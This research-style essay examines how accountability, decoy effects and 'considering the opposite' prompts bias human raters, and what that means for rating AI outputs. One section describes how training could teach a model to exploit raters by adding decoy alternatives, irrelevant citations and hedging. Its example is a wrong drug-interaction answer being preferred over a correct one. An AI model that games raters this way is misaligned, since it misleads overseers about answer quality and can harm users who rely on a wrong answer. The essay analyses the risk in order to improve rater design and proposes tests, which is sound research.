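Accountability had no clear influence on the compromise effect in this experiment. It increased the effect by only 2.6 percentage points on average, and for the televisions the effect was slightly smaller among accountable students. In an earlier pilot study with 147 students, accountability had strengthened both effects. Simonson notes that the warning was less convincing at two of the three universities, and that accountability did strengthen the compromise effect at the third. This last result is weak support, because patterns found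 by splitting the data after a null result can easily be due to chance.

A further study suggests why accountability might affect targets and compromises differently. Simonson asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They thought choosing a target would attract less criticism and be easier to justify. They thought choosing a middle option would also attract less criticism, but not that it would be easier to justify. When asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 picked someone who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked someone who tends to choose them. Some described people who favour the middle as "wishy washy".

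Avoiding criticism and having a good reason are different aims. A rater who is told only that a reviewer may look at the ratings might choose whatever seems least likely to be criticized. If raters must explain their ratings in writing, they also need a reason to give.

### Justifying a choice to others and to oneself

Connolly and colleagues repeated the test with 242 business students, who chose either a job for themselves or a plant manager for a company. One candidate scored 5 out of 9 in an interview and 80 out of 100 on a work sample, and another scored 7 and 66. The decoy matched one candidate on one score and was worse on the other. Half of the students saw a decoy that favoured the first option and half saw one that favoured the second, so about 50% should have chosen the target, the option their decoy favoured, if the decoy had no influence.

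In the control group, 68% chose the target. Another group expected to write an essay that a graduate student would evaluate, and knew that the researchers might interview them. In this group 76% chose the target, but the increase was not statistically significant. It came entirely from the hiring task, where the share rose from 66% to 83%, while the job task stayed at about 70%. Connolly and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which people choosing a salesperson showed the effect only when they expected to answer for the decision. Together with Simonson's results, this makes it fairly unlikely that accountability reduces the attraction effect, but it is much less clear when accountability increases the effect, and by how much. Only half of the accountable students in the 2013 experiment said they had expected to explain themselves, so a stronger warning may have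 a larger effect.

In their written accounts, 38% of the accountable students pointed out that the decoy was worse than the target, compared with 15% of the control group. Across all groups, 52 of the 53 students who pointed this out chose the target, compared with 52% of the other students. The students wrote these accounts after choosing, so some may have given a reason they hadn't used to make their choice. Either way, "C is clearly worse than B" is true but doesn't help a reviewer judge whether B is better than A.

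A third group read a warning that they might come to regret the decision, and only 41% of them chose the target. In a smaller experiment with 62 students, a similar warning lowered the share from 87% to 62%. Connolly and colleagues argue that people accept weaker reasons to satisfy others than to satisfy themselves. In the larger experiment, people were more likely to choose the target the more they thought about justifying the choice to others, and less likely the more they thought about justifying it to themselves.

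This is promising because such a short warning is easy to give. But the warning told people that they might regret their choice, which could have pushed some of them away from the obvious option without improving their reasoning. A rater also has much less to regret than someone choosing a job. And since neither the jobs nor the candidates had a known correct ranking, the experiment shows that the warning removed an inconsistency but can't show whether it led to better choices.

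### Whether the attraction effect survives outside tables of numbers

All of these experiments presented options as rows of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) doubted that the effect would occur when people could see or taste what they were choosing. They ran 19 studies in which at least one feature was not given as a number. Participants chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a mouldy orange as the decoy, or between hotel rooms shown in photographs.

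None of the 19 studies found an attraction effect, and in several the target became less popular. Ordinary grape drink's share fell from 53% to 39% when a watered-down version was added, although this could have been chance. The only statistically significant change was also a fall, from 70% to 52% for Volvic water when the decoy was a fictional brand called Duck Fart Spring Water. An unpleasant decoy might put people off similar options.

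Frederick and colleagues tested whether the numbers themselves made the difference by offering 507 people the same gambles in two formats. The safe gamble was a 73% chance of winning $197, and the risky one was a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, so both its chance and its prize were worse than the risky gamble's. When participants read the chances as percentages, adding the decoy doubled the risky gamble's share of choices from 14% to 28%. When they saw the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, its share barely changed, from 24% to 26%.

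A second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, gave almost the same result. The decoy raised the risky gamble's share of choices from 21% to 37% with percentages and from 34% to 35% with wheels. In a third experiment, some participants estimated the percentages from the wheels before choosing, but this did not restore the effect.

In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product. Only 11 attempts succeeded, fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance.

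Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many of the failures were to be expected. In their view, the effect occurs only when people have no strong preference between the two main options, notice that the target beats the decoy, and don't have strong feelings about the decoy. Someone who dislikes oranges won't choose one just because a mouldy orange is next to it. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the failures in the fruit and drinks studies. It explains the gambles less well, because people rarely chose the decoy in either format, which suggests they could see it was worse.

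Later evidence falls between the two positions. Castillo found the effect in risky choices, but it was smaller than researchers had thought. Two online experiments in Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) also found good evidence for it when people chose between points on a scatterplot rather than printed numbers, but a third was inconclusive. Perhaps people can see exactly where one option beats another on a scatterplot, as they can in a table, which is much harder with two photographs.

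AI outputs are mostly prose, so raters who simply read and choose may be largely unaffected by decoys. But if a rating form has them first score each answer for correctness, clarity and completeness and then shows the scores side by side, they see the kind of table in which the decoy effect is most reliable. The broader tendency to choose what is easy to defend does not depend on decoys and may be more of a problem for AI rating.

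### Different audiences accept different reasons

In the advertising experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, Brown had agency staff judge 12 advertisements privately. The staff then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Only some of them expected to be held accountable for their predictions.

Accountable staff from the research and account departments relied more on the data than their colleagues who were not accountable, while accountable staff from the creative department relied on it less. Each group seems to have leaned towards the method its own superiors respected, since supervisors of account and research staff tend to favour numbers and creative departments tend to favour empathy and personal judgment. Accountability therefore increased the differences between colleagues who were looking at the same advertisements.

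Accountability did have one clear benefit. When the data were a poor guide, accountable staff gave more weight to their own judgment, so they had evidently noticed how weak the data were. In the dilution experiments, by contrast, accountable students gave more weight to useless facts. But accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, regardless of how accurate the predictions were.

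The answer that is easiest to defend can also be the right one. Simonson and Nye (1992) found that accountability reduced the sunk cost effect, the tendency to keep investing in something because of what has already been spent on it. Many of their participants were business students who had learned in class to ignore sunk costs, so they had a good argument for the correct decision. In other studies, accountability has made people more committed to a failing course of action, perhaps because giving up would have meant admitting a mistake. Whether accountability helps may depend on whether people have heard a good argument for the right answer.

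Raters' preference for options that are easy to defend could matter for how rating guidelines are written. A guideline that explains why an unsupported citation is worthless helps raters justify rejecting a well-presented answer. If the guideline says only that good answers cite their sources, a rater can easily defend choosing the answer with the most citations.

### How AI outputs could exploit the preference

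Decoys could occur by accident when raters rank several outputs at once, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did. A language model often produces nearly identical answers, and a slightly worse version of an answer might help the better one beat a third answer that takes a different approach.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for this, because it gives each output a single score regardless of what else is on the list. The beer experiment shows how large the resulting error could be. When the decoy favoured the $2.80 beer, 87% of accountable students chose that beer and 11% chose the $1.90 one. To reproduce that ratio, a reward model would have to score the $2.80 beer about 2.1 points higher. When the decoy favoured the cheaper beer, the split was 53% to 44%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. Among students who chose in private, the lead changed much less, from 0.9 to 0.3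 points.

Training can't easily exploit decoys of this kind, because a model doesn't control which other outputs a rater will see, but it can change what the model puts in its own answer. The model can mention a worse alternative and explain why it is worse, which gives the rater the same argument that the decoy gave Connolly's students. It can describe two extreme views and recommend something in between. It can also cite sources, show its working or list its assumptions.

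Good answers also discuss both sides, cite sources and advise caution, so raters can't simply mark answers down for doing so. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take two particular medicines together, and the correct answer is no. One output gives that answer in a sentence. The other describes the arguments on both sides, cites a real article about one of the medicines and recommends a lower dose under supervision. A rater who can check the facts will reject the second output. A rater who can't, and who expects a reviewer to ask for reasons, can find far more reasons to give for choosing the second output, and so accepts a wrong answer while appearing conscientious.

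The experiments behind this argument concerned beer, gambles, jobs and advertisements, but a direct test on AI outputs would be fairly simple. Researchers could take pairs of answers with a known correct answer and add respectable but irrelevant support, such as genuine citations unrelated to the claim, to some of the wrong answers. They could then tell half of the raters to expect questions about their choices. If the added support led more raters to choose wrong answers in this group than in the other, accountability would be making raters give more weight to defensibility. The same test would work for AI models that act as judges, with an instruction to give reasons in place of the warning.

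### When more careful raters select worse outputs

A simple model shows how accountability could make individual ratings more careful and still lead to worse outputs. Suppose a rater gives each output a score with three ingredients:

score = q + λj + e

Here q is the output's true quality, j is its defensibility, e is random noise from haste or inattention, and λ is how much weight the rater gives to defensibility. The variables q, j and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σq, σj and σe. A developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

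Because the ingredients are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the scores is

S = √(σq² + λ²σj² + σe²)

The top score among n outputs is on average m × S above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 outputs, m is about 2.51. Only part of that lead reflects quality, namely quality's share of the variance, σq²/S². The expected quality of the selected output is therefore

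(σq² / S²) × m × S = m × σq² / S

Let quality have a standard deviation of 1. Without accountability, the rater ignores defensibility (λ = 0) but is careless (σe = 1.5). With accountability, the rater is much more careful (σe = 0.5) but gives defensibility a weight of 0.8. These numbers are invented for illustration. The table shows the expected quality of the selected output, in standard deviations above the average output.

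| Situation | Correlation between score and quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accountability | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Accountability, defensibility varies as much as quality (σj = 1) | 0.73 | 1.12 | 1.82 | 2.36 |
| Accountability, defensibility varies three times as much (σj = 3) | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.22 |

When outputs differ about as much in defensibility as in quality, accountability helps, because the reduction in noise outweighs the new bias. When they differ three times as much in defensibility as in quality, the same accountable rater selects worse outputs than the careless one. The developer could then generate 1,000 outputs and still get lower quality than the careless rater would have found among 100.

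Accountability helps in this model as long as λ²σj² is smaller than the reduction in noise variance. Here the noise variance falls from 2.25 to 0.25, a reduction of 2, so accountability stops helping once σj exceeds about 1.8. A trial on ordinary outputs might find a clear benefit that disappears when a developer starts using outputs that vary more in how well they are presented. Training for raters' approval could produce such outputs.

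The model is most open to question where it treats quality and defensibility as independent. True claims are often easier to support than false ones, as the sunk cost example suggests. If the two have a correlation of r, the expected quality becomes

m × (σq² + λrσqσj) / √(σq² + λ²σj² + 2λrσqσj + σe²)

In the worst case in the table, with σj = 3 and 100 outputs, a correlation of about 0.25 between defensibility and quality is enough for accountable raters to do as well as unaccountable ones. A correlation of 0.5 raises the expected quality to 1.80, almost as high as when defensibility varied no more than quality. With a correlation of −0.3, which might occur if the most polished answers tended to hide mistakes, the expected quality falls to 0.30, barely better than picking an output at random.

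Developers could estimate this correlation by having experts check a sample of outputs for correctness while other people, who don't know the experts' verdicts, rate how easy each output would be to defend. They would need to repeat this as the model changes, because training could alter the correlation as well as the spread. They could also try to raise the correlation by requiring reasons that are hard to give for a wrong answer, such as a calculation that a reviewer can repeat.

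## How considering the opposite works

Considering the opposite means looking for reasons against one's preferred answer. Raters who only have to explain why their chosen answer is better mostly give reasons they already had in mind. To consider the opposite, a rater who prefers answer A has to say, before submitting, what is wrong with A or what could make B the better answer. Axt and To suggest the same step for parole hearings, where board members would state why the opposite decision might be appropriate.

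Considering the opposite gives people a specific task, which they can do without believing that they are biased. An instruction to be fair gives them a goal but no method, and people who think they are already fair have no reason to change anything.

### Why asking people to be fair is not enough

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the two approaches in two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One experiment concerned evidence about capital punishment, because people tend to find a study more convincing when it supports their own side. The other concerned impressions of personality, which people tend to test by looking for confirmation. For example, someone who expects a stranger to be outgoing may ask about parties and never about quiet evenings.

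Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others considered the opposite, either because they were told to or because the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable. For a study on capital punishment, this could mean asking whether its methods would seem equally sound if it had reached the other conclusion.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. Participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, since the instruction to be fair made the researchers' aim more obvious. An AI rating platform could similarly use its materials to show raters a possible objection instead of relying on them to think of one.

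More motivation can sometimes remove the same bias. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, cite an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which participants who expected to justify their judgments and have them compared with experts' judgments did not favour evidence for their own side.

### Reasons for, reasons against and both

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) studied overconfidence with quiz questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For each of ten questions, participants chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they first filled in a grid with "all the possible reasons that you can find" for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings. They also rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7.

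Without the grid, the 68 participants in the analysis were 72.0% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time. With it, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, so their overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation from the reported test statistic gives a range of −1 to +9 percentage points for the true change.

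Koriat and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely people's stated probabilities match their results. If someone is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the two, so zero is perfect:

calibration score = Σ nₖ (pₖ − cₖ)² / N

Here pₖ is a level of confidence, nₖ is the number of answers given at that level, cₖ is the share of those answers that were right, and N is the total number of answers. The score fell from 0.022 to 0.005. Its square root, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from about 15 percentage points to about 7.

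A second experiment, with 200 people, tested the effects of different kinds of reasons. Everyone answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, then wrote down the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, depending on their group, before stating their confidence. The table compares each group's answers on the two sets of questions.

| Reasons written | People | Right answers | Average confidence | Calibration score |
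|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against the chosen answer | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, probably because people think of such reasons anyway. This also suggests that the extra effort was not what helped the others. Koriat and colleagues mention a similar finding on hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along. Having people explain an outcome that had not occurred reduced the bias, but warning them about it or urging them to work harder did not.

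Only the group that wrote a reason against its answer showed a statistically significant improvement in calibration. But the calibration score, where lower is better, fell by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that wrote one reason for and one against, so the experiment doesn't show that an objection works better alone. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both, the objection often just qualified the supporting reason. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve.

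The first experiment points to a possible weakness in this method. People's confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons they had listed for it (a correlation of 0.56) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it (0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to list objections made people less confident in general, but that they still used the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surer of. Raters who responded this way would become slightly less sure of every answer, when they should become much less sure of answers with serious flaws.

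### Arguing against a number

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number seen, is hard to remove. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) cites experiments in which neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about the bias reduced it. The paper's explanation is that someone asked whether a car is worth more or less than 5,000 marks first thinks of reasons it might be worth that much. These reasons are still easy to recall when the person names a price. Arguing against the number should bring other facts to mind and so weaken its influence.

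Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, tested this idea with 172 students in the spring of 1993. The students were given a number, either 30% or 70%, and said whether the chance of American troops going into action in the former Yugoslavia within a year was above or below it. Some then wrote a reason that agreed with the number, and others wrote one that contradicted it. Finally, everyone gave their own estimate of the chance.

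Mussweiler and colleagues tested 60 experts at garages and car dealers, all with more than five years in the business. The experimenter arrived in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or 5,000 with other experts, and asked whether this was too high or too low. With half of the experts, he added that a friend had called the figure too high (or too low) and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?" Then he asked for the expert's own estimate. The table shows the average estimates from both experiments.

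| Judgment | Reasons requested | After the low number | After the high number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of military action | None | 29.5% | 53.5% | 24.0 points |
| Chance of military action | One that agreed with the number | 28.8% | 46.0% | 17.2 points |
| Chance of military action | One that contradicted the number | 35.3% | 41.5% | 6.2 points |
| Value of the car | None | 2,520 marks | 3,563 marks | 1,043 marks |
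| Value of the car | Arguments against the number | 2,783 marks | 3,130 marks | 347 marks |

Arguing against the number reduced its influence by about three-quarters among the students and two-thirds among the car experts. It also reduced the influence of an obviously meaningless number. In another of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, 190 students treated the last two digits of their social security number as a probability, then estimated the chance that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election. For every ten-point increase in this number, estimates rose by 3.1 points among students who gave no reason, 2.7 among those whose reason agreed with the number and 1.1 among those whose reason contradicted it.

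In the car experiment, the friend's remark was also a hint. An expert who hears that someone else thinks 5,000 marks is too much may lower the estimate without thinking of any arguments. Mussweiler and colleagues found that experts who listed more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates, but the correlation was weak and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

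It is also unclear whether the experts became more accurate. An independent expert thought a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Arguing against the number brought the average estimates closer to 3,300 overall but slightly further from 4,500. The troop and election questions had no known correct probability, so in those experiments too, a smaller gap shows only that an arbitrary number had less influence.

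Mussweiler and colleagues' second experiment suggests how arguments reduce anchoring. They asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely another politician was to become a candidate. Before estimating, each student compared one probability with 20% and the other with 80%, numbers they believed were random. Some then listed three arguments that the events would happen, some listed three that they would not, and the rest listed none.

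The arguments moved estimates in the direction argued for, whichever number the students had seen. Students who argued against the high number ended up 0.26 standard deviations below the average estimate, and those who argued against the low number ended up 0.12 above it, so the correction went too far. This reversal may be due to chance, because each group had about ten students, but it shows how the method could fail. If arguments push a judgment without removing the original bias, the two cancel out only when they happen to be equally strong.

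Arguments supporting the number also moved estimates in this experiment, whereas supporting reasons made little difference in the experiments by Koriat and colleagues and by Chapman and Johnson. One explanation is that people can easily think of one supporting reason on their own, but not three.

### Considering any plausible alternative

The alternative doesn't have to be the opposite. Hirt and Markman studied a bias that arises when people explain how something might happen, which makes it seem more likely to them. The usual remedy is to have them explain the opposite outcome as well. There are at least three ways this could work:

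- People average the two outcomes they have explained.
- They become confused and retreat to the middle of the scale.
- They realise that the outcome is hard to predict and start imagining other possibilities too.

All three usually lead to milder judgments when a question has only two possible outcomes, so Hirt and Markman used a question with three. In their first experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. A taste for risk might make firefighters better (a positive relationship), make them worse (a negative one) or have no effect. Some students explained why one of these might be true, some explained two and some gave no explanation. The students then rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

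Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2. The average was 5.9 for those who explained only a negative relationship, 8.1 for those who explained only the absence of a relationship, and 10.1 for those who explained only a positive one. These averages give a rough idea of what each mechanism predicts for students who explained two relationships. If those students imagine a fuller range of possibilities, their ratings should be close to those of students who explained nothing.

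| Relationships explained | Averaging | Retreating to the middle | Imagining more possibilities | Actual ratings, by order of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative and none | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 and 8.5 |
| Positive and none | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 and 8.6 |
| Positive and negative | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.7 and 8.9 |

The ratings fit the third mechanism best. Students who explained two relationships were as confident in their ratings as everyone else, which counts against the idea that they were confused. When they gave reasons for their ratings, they mentioned relationships they had not explained roughly as often as the ones they had explained.

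The second experiment suggests that people need not recall contrary evidence for their bias to fall. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students facts about two high school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Students who explained a convincing win by one team then favoured that team in their predictions. The bias disappeared if they also explained a narrow win by the same team, although neither explanation supported the other team. The facts these students remembered still favoured the team whose wins they had explained. Recalling contrary evidence may still be why arguing against a number reduces anchoring, because the two biases may work differently.

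The third experiment showed that the alternative has to be plausible. It involved 115 baseball fans and the seven teams in one division of the 1993 season. Fans who explained nothing gave the Montreal Expos a 46% chance of winning the division, and those who explained an Expos win gave them 69%. Also explaining a win by the St. Louis Cardinals brought the estimate back to 45%, and explaining one by the Chicago Cubs brought it to 51%. Explaining a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to succeed, lowered it only to 64%.

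Fans who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, though they had not been asked about that team. This is the best evidence that considering one plausible alternative leads people to think of others. These fans also became less confident in their predictions about the Expos. Axt and To list increased uncertainty as one of the likely ways that considering alternatives works. Both findings can be right if people become less certain of their favourite without becoming confused about the whole question.

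For a rater, a plausible alternative might be that an answer's citation is real but doesn't support the claim. For most answers, the rater could easily dismiss the possibility that the whole answer is invented, and dismissing it might even reassure them.

However, Hirt and Markman removed a bias that their own experiments had created. In all three experiments, people who had explained nothing did about as well as those who had explained two plausible outcomes. Requiring raters to explain only why their chosen answer is better might create a similar bias. If so, adding a second text field for the rejected answer would mainly remove the bias created by the first. Koriat and colleagues' results make this less worrying, since writing one supporting reason did not make people more confident.

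### When milder judgments are better judgments

If considering the opposite simply makes people less sure of everything, it will help only those who were already overconfident. Suppose two raters each decide which of two answers is correct in 100 pairs. Both are 90% confident about 50 pairs and 70% confident about the other 50. Rater A is overconfident and gets 75% of the first group right and 60% of the second. Rater B is well calibrated and gets 90% and 70% right.

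Suppose that a prompt to consider the opposite moves every judgment 40% of the way towards 50%, the point of complete uncertainty. A confidence of 90% becomes 74%, and 70% becomes 62%.

| Rater | Right when initially 90% confident | Right when initially 70% confident | Calibration score before | Calibration score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overconfident | 75% | 60% | 0.0163 | 0.0003 |
| B, well calibrated | 90% | 70% | 0 | 0.0160 |

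After the prompt, rater A's score is ((0.74 − 0.75)² + (0.62 − 0.60)²) / 2, or about 0.0003, and rater B's is ((0.74 − 0.90)² + (0.62 − 0.70)²) / 2, or 0.0160. The prompt makes rater A almost perfectly calibrated and leaves rater B about as badly calibrated as rater A was at first. A study that tested only people like rater A would make the prompt seem to improve judgment.

Neither rater has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each still chooses the same answer in every pair as before and is still surest about the same pairs. The prompt therefore changes the training data only if the platform records how strongly raters prefer the winner, not just which answer won. In that case, it makes rater A's labels more realistic and rater B's less so.

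Considering the opposite improves choices only if it makes raters notice something that changes their minds. A developer could test this by giving raters pairs whose correct answer is known, with and without the prompt, and comparing both their choices and their confidence. The test should include some pairs on which raters are already well calibrated, because a general loss of confidence would make their calibration worse on those pairs.

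## Where considering the opposite fails or backfires

In many of the successful experiments on considering the opposite, people wrote a single reason against a judgment. Asking for ten reasons can instead make people surer of the judgment they were supposed to question.

### When objections are hard to find

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) showed this with hindsight bias. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. These students then listed either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. Other students estimated one side's chances without knowing the outcome. The first experiment had 56 participants. The second had 79 and added a group that knew the outcome but listed no thoughts. The table shows how likely students thought it had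 been that the reported winner would win.

| Experiment | Outcome unknown | Known, no thoughts listed | Known, two thoughts | Known, ten thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44.8% | – | 55.3% | 75.9% |
| Second | 48.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 68.0% |

In the second experiment, knowing the outcome raised estimates by about 10 percentage points. Asking students to list ten counterarguments doubled this bias to about 20 points, even though they came up with 8.8 on average. Listing two seemed to reduce the bias a little, but each group had only about 20 people. A rough calculation from the reported test statistic suggests the true effect could be anywhere from a 13-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The experiments are therefore better evidence that asking for many counterarguments increases bias than that asking for a few reduces it.

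Sanna and colleagues attribute the harm to how hard the task felt. Students asked for ten thoughts typically rated its difficulty at 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for two. They may have concluded that if other outcomes were so hard to imagine, there couldn't have been many. In an earlier experiment, people who recalled 12 times they had been assertive considered themselves less assertive than people who recalled six. The pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty on background music.

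Two related papers support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes also became more confident in the actual outcome, presumably because frowning made the task feel harder. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge, whose judgments tended to shift the other way.

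A rater who struggles to find fault with an answer may likewise decide that it must be right. This is often sensible, because correct answers are usually harder to fault. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, and a rater finds no objection to 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An answer to which the rater finds no objection is then correct with a probability of (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 90%. But if the wrong answers are so persuasive that the rater finds no objection to 80% of them, the probability is only 82%, barely above the initial 80%, although the rater may feel just as reassured.

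### Writing objections and reading them

People who struggle to think of objections could read someone else's instead. Siebert and Siebert (2023) compared the two approaches in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. Participants read about an invented study suggesting that risk-taking firefighters are more successful, then learned that the study had never taken place. The comparison covers the 251 of 366 participants who still leaned further towards the study's conclusion than they had at the start.

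One group saw an example of an argument for the opposite conclusion and wrote at least three of their own. Another group read three such arguments. A third read an explanation of why people cling to discredited beliefs, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table shows average opinions on a scale from 1 (cautious firefighters are more successful) to 7 (risk-takers are more successful).

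| Group | At the start | After the retraction | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Control | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Writing arguments removed about a third of the false study's lasting influence, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Reading about the bias worked just as well (0.44) and took less effort. Reading supplied arguments removed all of the influence (1.36), perhaps because they were better than the arguments people came up with themselves.

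However, three persuasive but wrong arguments might have moved people just as far. The experiment measured whether opinions returned to where they had started, and those starting opinions were not necessarily correct. Reading ready-made objections, including ones written by an AI, could likewise lead raters to abandon a correct judgment.

### Partial success with supplier ratings

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024) tested considering the opposite on a task closer to AI rating. The 406 participants, who averaged more than six years' experience evaluating suppliers, scored a supplier from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery. They first saw its cost score from a year earlier, either 2 or 8. Some then gave two reasons why the old score was too low or too high.

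People who saw the high score and argued against it gave lower ratings for cost (by 0.33 standard deviations) and quality (by 0.31). Their ratings for service and delivery did not change significantly. People who argued against the low score did not significantly change any of their ratings. The two reductions are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which does not account for the possibility that the method makes things worse.

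The prompt seems to have worked better on the decision that followed. Without it, people who had seen the high score put their chance of using the supplier again at 73.5%, and those who had seen the low score put it at 60.1%. With the prompt, the figures were 68.2% and 65.9%. The gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to 2, and a rough calculation puts the true reduction between 2 and 20 points. Wong tested the high and low scores separately, which makes it easier to miss a change in the gap between them.

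### Police officers and an innocent suspect

Considering the opposite can also change how people reason without changing what they conclude. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues gave 293 current and future German police officers material from a real Dutch murder case. The main suspect had a history of sexual interest in children and had confessed, but he was innocent and spent years in prison before the real killer was identified.

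Half of the officers first named the most likely culprit and listed the evidence against that person. The other half described two ways the crime could have happened. Everyone then received new evidence that the suspect could not have reached the park until seven minutes before the crime ended. Some officers listed ways this evidence supported their first analysis, while others listed ways it contradicted that analysis. Finally, all the officers proposed three further investigative steps and rated the suspect's guilt from 0 to 100.

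| First task | Looked for support | Looked for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Name a suspect | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Describe two scenarios | 44.3 | 44.7 |

Looking for contradictions did not lower the innocent man's rating. To measure the evidence for this null result, Lenz and colleagues compared five statistical models, which they considered equally likely beforehand. In one, neither instruction affected the ratings, and the other four allowed for different combinations of effects. A Bayes factor states how probable the data are under a model compared with the no-effect model. The factors for the other four were 0.157, 0.148, 0.021 and 0.004, so the probability of no effect rose from 20% to

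1 / (1 + 0.157 + 0.148 + 0.021 + 0.004) = 75%

This figure depends on which models the researchers compared and how large an effect they expected. The averages lead to a similar conclusion. Officers who looked for contradictions rated the suspect 1.2 points guiltier than the others did, but a rough calculation gives a range from 4 points less guilty to 6 points more.

The instruction to look for contradictions did make officers more likely to propose steps that could prove a theory wrong. This evidence is weaker than the result on guilt, because the two coders classifying the proposals agreed on only 56% of those they both read, and the difference disappeared when the analysis left out officers who had not followed their instructions properly.

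Lenz and colleagues suggest that a brief instruction is too weak to change an established belief, and that the extra mental effort may even push people back towards intuition. They think critical questions might be needed at every stage of an investigation. There may also have been little bias to remove. In a small pilot study, people who read only the incriminating material rated the suspect's guilt at 51, not reliably higher than the 41 they gave to an unknown person. Since every officer had to write about the new evidence, even those who looked for support could hardly overlook it.

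### Structured methods for professionals

Intelligence analysts have a more thorough procedure, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to reduce confirmation bias. Analysts draw up a table with possible explanations in columns and evidence in rows, and note in each cell whether the evidence fits the explanation. They remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

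Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, describe a trial in which half of 50 analysts learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) before assessing four hypotheses. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others and were less consistent in their reasoning. Most of them didn't follow ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. In another trial, with 191 law students, those trained in ACH judged a suspect's guilt about the same as those who had only read about cognitive bias, and only about a third of the ACH-trained students used the ACH table.

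The table's layout may also be a problem. In an experiment by Dhami and colleagues with 161 university staff and students, 62% of those who saw an ACH table chose the hypothesis that looked best on supporting evidence alone. When the hypotheses were in rows instead, 39% did.

Their second experiment raises doubts about the rule itself. Among 62 Dutch military analysts, two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and 98% of these changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied purely on contrary evidence changed theirs, though that group had about nine people, so the percentage is very uncertain. A rater who counts objections without weighing them could similarly prefer an answer with one invented statistic to an answer with two spelling mistakes.

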